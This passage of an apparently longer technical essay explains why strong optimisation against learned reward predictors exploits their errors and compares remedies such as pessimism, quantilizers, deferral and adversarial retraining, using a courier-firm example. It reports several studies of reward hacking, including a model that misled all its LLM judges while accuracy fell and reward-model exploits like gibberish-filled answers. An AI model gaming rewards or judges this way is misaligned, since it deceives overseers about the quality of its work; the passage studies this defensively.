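The least accurate version of the model was by far the best for planning. The researchers suggest that a more accurate model makes the differences between plans look sharper, so the search chooses extreme movements, while a vaguer model leads to more moderate ones. They call this explanation plausible, but they didn't measure the errors on the chosen plans, so we can't single out either premise.

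*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) finds that improvements in planning follow a decision-based measure more closely than prediction error. The robots tested had short tasks and nearly always succeeded, which left little room for a predictor to harm their performance.

### What about designing proteins and molecules?

Protein designers also search against learned scores, but they seldom know the true reward, because measuring it requires making and testing the protein. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to the protein PD-L1. The search could build on six known frameworks. At each stage, it shifted effort towards the candidates with the highest confidence scores from one structure-prediction model. A second model, not used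 in the search, checked the final designs.

The search spent 53% of its effort on a framework that scored well on the first model, but none of the resulting designs passed the second model's check. The two models predicted different positions for the designs against their target. This looks like a large error in the first model, but the second could also be wrong, and no laboratory test showed which was. Despite the wasted effort, this method produced more passing designs than any other because it did well with other frameworks.

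*Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers trained programs to generate molecules that a learned predictor scored highly, then rescored the molecules with other predictors. The ranking of the programs stayed much the same. But all the predictors were trained on the same data, so they may share errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a test on real molecules would be. A stable ranking of programs also doesn't show that the scores of individual molecules were right.

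### Did anyone measure the gaps as well as the errors?

Several of these experiments measure errors on the options the planner chose. Liu and colleagues ran all eight candidates from the same state, so they could also measure how often the model picked the best one. Zhang and Li did something similar for sets of 64 candidates. According to *pico-WAM* (2026), a study of planning in a small world model, an earlier project, AD-WM, also measured regret and ranking quality.

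None of the results described here gives the gap in true reward between the best and second-best candidates together with the biases of the best and chosen ones. Regret can't replace the gap, because a planner may lose 2 by picking the second-best candidate when the gap is 2, or by passing over a hundred better candidates when the gap is 0.01. Where the true reward is either right or wrong, or where a single answer loses most of a standard deviation, a large error is the only reasonable explanation. In the other cases, the division into near-ties and large errors is an inference from averages. Experimenters who run every candidate in a simulator already have the data to check this inference.

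## What would make a guarantee hold again?

Strong search undermines the guarantee by reaching options whose bias exceeds ε, so the most direct remedy is to forbid those options. If the courier firm knows that the bias on each of plans A, B and C is below 0.9, and limits its planner to those three, the half-gap proof applies again and the planner chooses plan A.

The guarantee then covers only the permitted plans. Suppose the firm also has an untried plan F, on which the bias could be as large as 5. If F is truly worth 5, its predicted reward might be 10 and plan A's 9.1, so a planner that considers F could choose it and lose 5. A planner that has to ignore F avoids this loss, but it loses 5 if F is truly worth 15.

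The firm must also work out which options to permit. A low average error on past data limits the error on any option that makes up a large share of that data, but with a million possible plans, hardly any plan does. The firm can permit more options if it knows how fast the bias changes between similar ones. Suppose it tests a 9:00 departure, finds a bias of at most 0.01, and knows that the bias changes by at most 0.01 per hour. Every departure within two hours of 9:00 then has a bias of at most 0.03. But the test at 9:00 does not show how fast the bias changes, so the firm has to assume that rate or test other times too.

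### How does pessimism limit the loss?

A cutoff treats an option just inside the limit as trustworthy and one just outside as worthless. A pessimistic planner instead gives each option its own error bar, u(a), a number that the size of that option's bias doesn't exceed. It then chooses the option with the highest r̂(a) − u(a). Write â for this option. If every error bar is valid, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − u(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − u(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2u(a*).

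The first inequality holds because the predictor overestimates the reward of â by at most u(â), and the second because â has the highest score. The third holds because the predictor underestimates the reward of a* by at most u(a*). The regret is therefore at most 2u(a*), however wide the error bars on the other options are.

A weaker form of the half-gap condition is also sufficient. The score of a* is at least r(a*) − 2u(a*), and no other option can score more than its true reward. So the planner chooses a* whenever u(a*) is less than half the gap, however large the biases on other options are.

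With an error bar of 0.9, plan A scores at least 8.2. If plan F is truly worth 5, it scores at most 5, so the planner rejects it. If F is truly worth 15 and both predictions are exact, F scores 10 and A scores 9.1, so the planner chooses F. But if the predictor underrates F by 2, F scores only 8, and the planner stays with A and loses 5. The theorem allows a loss of up to 10 here because the best plan, F, has the wide error bar.

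Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a similar result for programs that learn to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of past data. At each step, the program estimates an action's reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts an error bar. The program's regret is at most twice the expected sum of the error bars along the best policy's path. With 100 steps and error bars of 0.01 on that path, the regret is at most 2. The result needs good data only on the best policy's path, whereas much of the earlier theory assumed that the data covered every state and action reasonably well.

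Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger of acting without error bars using a planner that estimates each action's reward as the average of its recorded rewards. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and has 10,000 recorded trials, while 999 other actions are worth 0 and have one trial each. If each trial has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 999 single-trial estimates averages about 3.2, so a planner that picks the highest estimate almost certainly picks a worthless action. For all 1,000 error bars to hold at once with 95% probability, each must extend about 4.1 standard errors on each side of its estimate, which is 0.04 for the best action and 4.1 for the others. Since 0.04 is far below half the gap in reward between the best action and the rest, the pessimistic planner picks the best action with at least 95% probability.

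### Where do valid error bars come from?

In this example, the planner knows how noisy the trials are and has at least one for every action. If an action had no trials, the planner couldn't calculate a finite error bar for it without assuming something about how the actions are related. In their main worked case, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and movements depend on weighted sums of known features. The error bar for an untried plan is then narrow if the data contain many plans with similar features, and wide otherwise. If the assumption is wrong, the error bars may be too narrow, and the proof no longer applies.

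Neural networks seldom come with such a formula, so a common substitute is an ensemble, a group of predictors that differ in their training data or random settings. The planner treats their disagreement as an error bar. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how well disagreement indicates bad answers. They trained two reward models on comparisons made by a larger gold model, following Gao and colleagues' design.

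On a language model's ordinary answers, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score, so it was almost useless for telling good answers from bad. The correlation was −0.70 on strange answers that the researchers had searched for. But they searched for answers that the second model scored badly, so the −0.70 result is little evidence about errors that both models make.

If two predictors both overrate plan C by 8, their scores for C are the same, so the planner gives C an error bar of zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it. It also points out that error bars calculated from the limited number of human comparisons leave out the uncertainty that comes from the model's earlier, general training on text.

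More recent evidence supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers, using rewards from language models that judged its solutions. When the model was its own judge, the reward kept rising late in training while accuracy fell. The researchers then used several judges, hoping they would have different weaknesses. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training. The model apparently found ways to mislead all the judges, and in that case subtracting their disagreement wouldn't have helped either.

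### What if the firm knows only the average error?

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies on a base distribution that its designers trust, and needs no error bars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks actions by predicted reward and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

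Let D(a) be the base probability of option a. The kept options have a total probability of q, so the program picks each of them with probability D(a)/q and never picks the rest. (If several options tie at the cutoff, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares out the remaining probability among them in proportion to D, which respects the same limit.) Now give each option a cost c(a) that is never negative, such as the amount by which the predictor overrates it or a harm that the reward omits. Since no option's probability exceeds D(a)/q,

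expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

If the predictor overrates one option in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks an overrated option at most 1% of the time, however large the overestimates are and however many options there are. This bound depends on the quantilizer choosing at random, because a planner that always took the option ranked exactly at the top 1% mark might always pick something the base distribution almost never produces.

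Restoring the guarantee this way means giving up some reward. Suppose again that true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the predictor is exact except that it overrates one option in 10,000 by 1, whatever that option's true reward.

| q | Chance of an overrated option | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.95 |
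| 0.01% | 100% | 0.50 |

The best q in this example is about 1%, the square root of the share of overrated options. The firm would have to know that share to find the best q. If each overrated option also did harm worth 1,000, the expected harm would be 0.1 under the base distribution, 1 at q = 10% and 10 at q = 1%, so the firm would want a q much larger than 1%.

By the Nq limit, picking the best of 100 random options makes any group of options at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. A quantilizer with q = 1% has the same limit. With an exact predictor and rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 has an average reward of 0.990 and the quantilizer 0.995. For a given limit, no rule achieves a higher average predicted reward than the quantilizer.

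### Which base distribution deserves trust?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If the courier firm uses its past plans as the base, the quantilizer can never choose plan F, because F has zero probability in that base. If the firm uses a base that gives every possible plan equal probability, it has no reason to think the average plan is safe.

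Repeated choices add to the risk. A 1% chance of an overrated option each day becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 days. If the planner quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 10%, it can make one course of action ten billion times as likely as before. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans can make it at most ten times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected rewards.

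The guarantee also depends on how the firm averages the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor overrates half the options by 10 and underrates the other half by 10. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer will mostly pick overrated options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the firm knows only an average in which errors cancel like this, and the biases have no limit, it has a guarantee only if it copies the base distribution exactly. If it knows a limit on how much the predictor overrates any option, the best guarantee comes from either the argmax or copying, not from quantilizing, so the firm loses its main reason to quantilize.

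Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot was supposed to move forward, but its program was rewarded for how far the robot leaned forward. A program trained to maximise that reward made the robot lean over and fall. The quantilizers learned by copying only the human attempts with the highest misleading reward, and they beat the maximising program on all three tasks. But on two tasks, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than a program that copied all the human attempts. On the robot task, quantilizing with q = 1% did substantially better than copying all the attempts.

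*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the broader idea of making agents optimise less strongly. It predicts that this would significantly reduce performance, because it would restrict useful planning as well as harmful planning, and that the added safety would probably not be worth the loss. In the table above, though, the loss is small at q = 1%, because the base distribution already contains many excellent options. The loss would be large for a problem that only one option in a billion solves.

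### Can the search be strong if the average error is low?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much a language model's answers can improve when the reward model's mean squared error is ε², averaged over the language model's own distribution of answers. Because ε² is an average, the bias on some answers may be much larger than ε. In best-of-N sampling, the square of the largest error among the N answers is at most the sum of all N squared errors, which averages Nε². The largest error therefore averages at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 answers but 1 for 10,000, and a bound of 1 is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

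A search's success also depends on how often the language model produces good answers. Huang and colleagues call this coverage and measure it by a number C. If the program must match the average quality of the best 1% of answers, C is 100, because choosing only among those answers makes each of them 100 times as likely. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √C·ε/4, which is 0.025 when C = 100 and ε = 0.01. Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N sometimes has a regret of order ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

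Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by

(r̂(a) − λ)/β,

or by zero if this is negative. The number β sets how cautious the program is, and the program chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It estimates λ from a sample of answers. Then it draws new ones, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first that it accepts.

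Suppose half of a language model's answers have a true reward of 0.4 and half 0.6. The reward model is exact except that it rates one answer in 10,000 at 1. With β = 0.1, λ is about 0.4, so answers rated 0.4 get a multiplier of zero, those rated 0.6 get about 2, and the overrated ones get about 6. The program returns an overrated answer about 0.06% of the time, however many answers it samples. A best-of-N planner that samples 100,000 answers would return one almost every time.

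The multiplier depends on the size of the predicted reward as well as its rank, whereas a quantilizer treats all the options it keeps alike. Both methods rely on limiting how much more likely any option can become. Huang and colleagues' method penalises departures from the base distribution instead of using a separate error bar for each answer, because a low average error is the weakest evidence of accuracy for answers that the base distribution rarely produces.

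In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the new method's accuracy stayed roughly steady or rose. But the best β for this method depends on C and ε, which the designers may not know. If β is too small, the program relies too much on its predictions, and if β is too large, it stays close to the base distribution.

### Why not wait until the choice is clear?

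A planner can also act only when the predicted gap between the top two options exceeds 2ε, and otherwise gather more information or ask a person. If each option a has its own error bound u(a), the planner acts only when r̂(â) − u(â) is greater than r̂(a) + u(a) for every rival a. Under either rule, any option the planner chooses itself is the best one, as long as the bounds are valid.

A planner that acts only when its top two predicted rewards differ by more than 2ε will rarely act where near-ties are common. With 10,000 options whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.001, the gap would almost never exceed 2ε, even if the predictions were exact. If the options form a continuum and predicted reward varies continuously across them, the gap is always zero, so the planner never acts.

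More data would help, but the planner needs the most data when the true gap is small, and choosing the better action then gains little. It is sure to pass the test only if ε is below a quarter of the true gap. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, a gap of 0.001 requires four million times as much data as a gap of 2. The extra data would improve each decision by at most 0.001, and the vans may have to wait while it is collected.

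A more practical rule is to ignore differences that don't matter. If the only plans within 2ε of the top prediction are versions of plan A, the firm can let the planner choose any of them, because the best plan must be among them. The firm should ask a person only when those versions differ in something the reward omits, such as whether drivers leave their engines running. This requires a list of these omissions, and the firm may not think of all of them in advance.

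### Do new errors keep appearing after retraining?

Adversarial retraining uses search to find the predictor's errors, adds them to the training data and trains the predictor again. If it works, the largest error a strong search can find shrinks, and the planner can safely use more of its options.

Bukharin and colleagues automated the process for reward models by training a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They attacked three of the best reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

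The researchers then retrained smaller reward models from scratch, adding about 1,000 pairs that each contained one of these bad answers and an ordinary answer marked as preferred. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the new reward models for two to three times as long before their answers got worse. In the experiment with a gold model, though, the language models' best score was only slightly higher. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 bad answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar.

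When an attack stops working, it shows only that this particular search can't find more errors. The search doesn't target answers that both reward models overrate. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) alternated between training an adversary to beat a program that plays the board game Go and training the program to resist it. After the final round, the researchers could still train a new adversary that beat the program. An opponent in Go is different from a search over predicted rewards, but in both cases, removing the known errors doesn't remove all the others.

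The courier firm could check for remaining errors by keeping the retrained predictor fixed and measuring the true reward of the plan its planner chooses in each of 300 new, randomly selected decisions. If it finds no large overestimate, it can be 95% confident that large overestimates affect fewer than 1% of its choices. Unlike a test on random plans, this test covers the plans that the search finds. But the result applies only to that predictor and that strength of search, so the firm has to repeat the test each time it retrains the predictor.

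### How much does each remedy need to know?

| Remedy | What the designers must know | What they can then guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A bias bound for every permitted option | Regret of at most 2ε compared with the best permitted option |
| Pessimism | A valid error bar for every option | Regret of at most 2u(a*) |
| Quantilizer | The average cost under the base distribution | At most 1/q times that cost |
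| Inference-time pessimism | The mean squared error under the base distribution, and its coverage | Average regret of order √C·ε |
| Deferral | A bias bound for every option considered | No wrong choice when the planner acts |
| Retraining | The true reward of the options that search finds | Nothing until a new bound or test is in place |

Restriction and pessimism can restore the original claim that the planner chooses the best option, if the gap is large enough. Deferral can too, when the planner acts. All three need bounds that hold for every option in question, and no sample of tests can establish those bounds without further assumptions. The two methods that rely on averages limit only the expected loss. Their premises are easier to check because the firm can estimate an average by testing options drawn from the base distribution, if the sample is large enough to include the rare errors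 that contribute most to the average.
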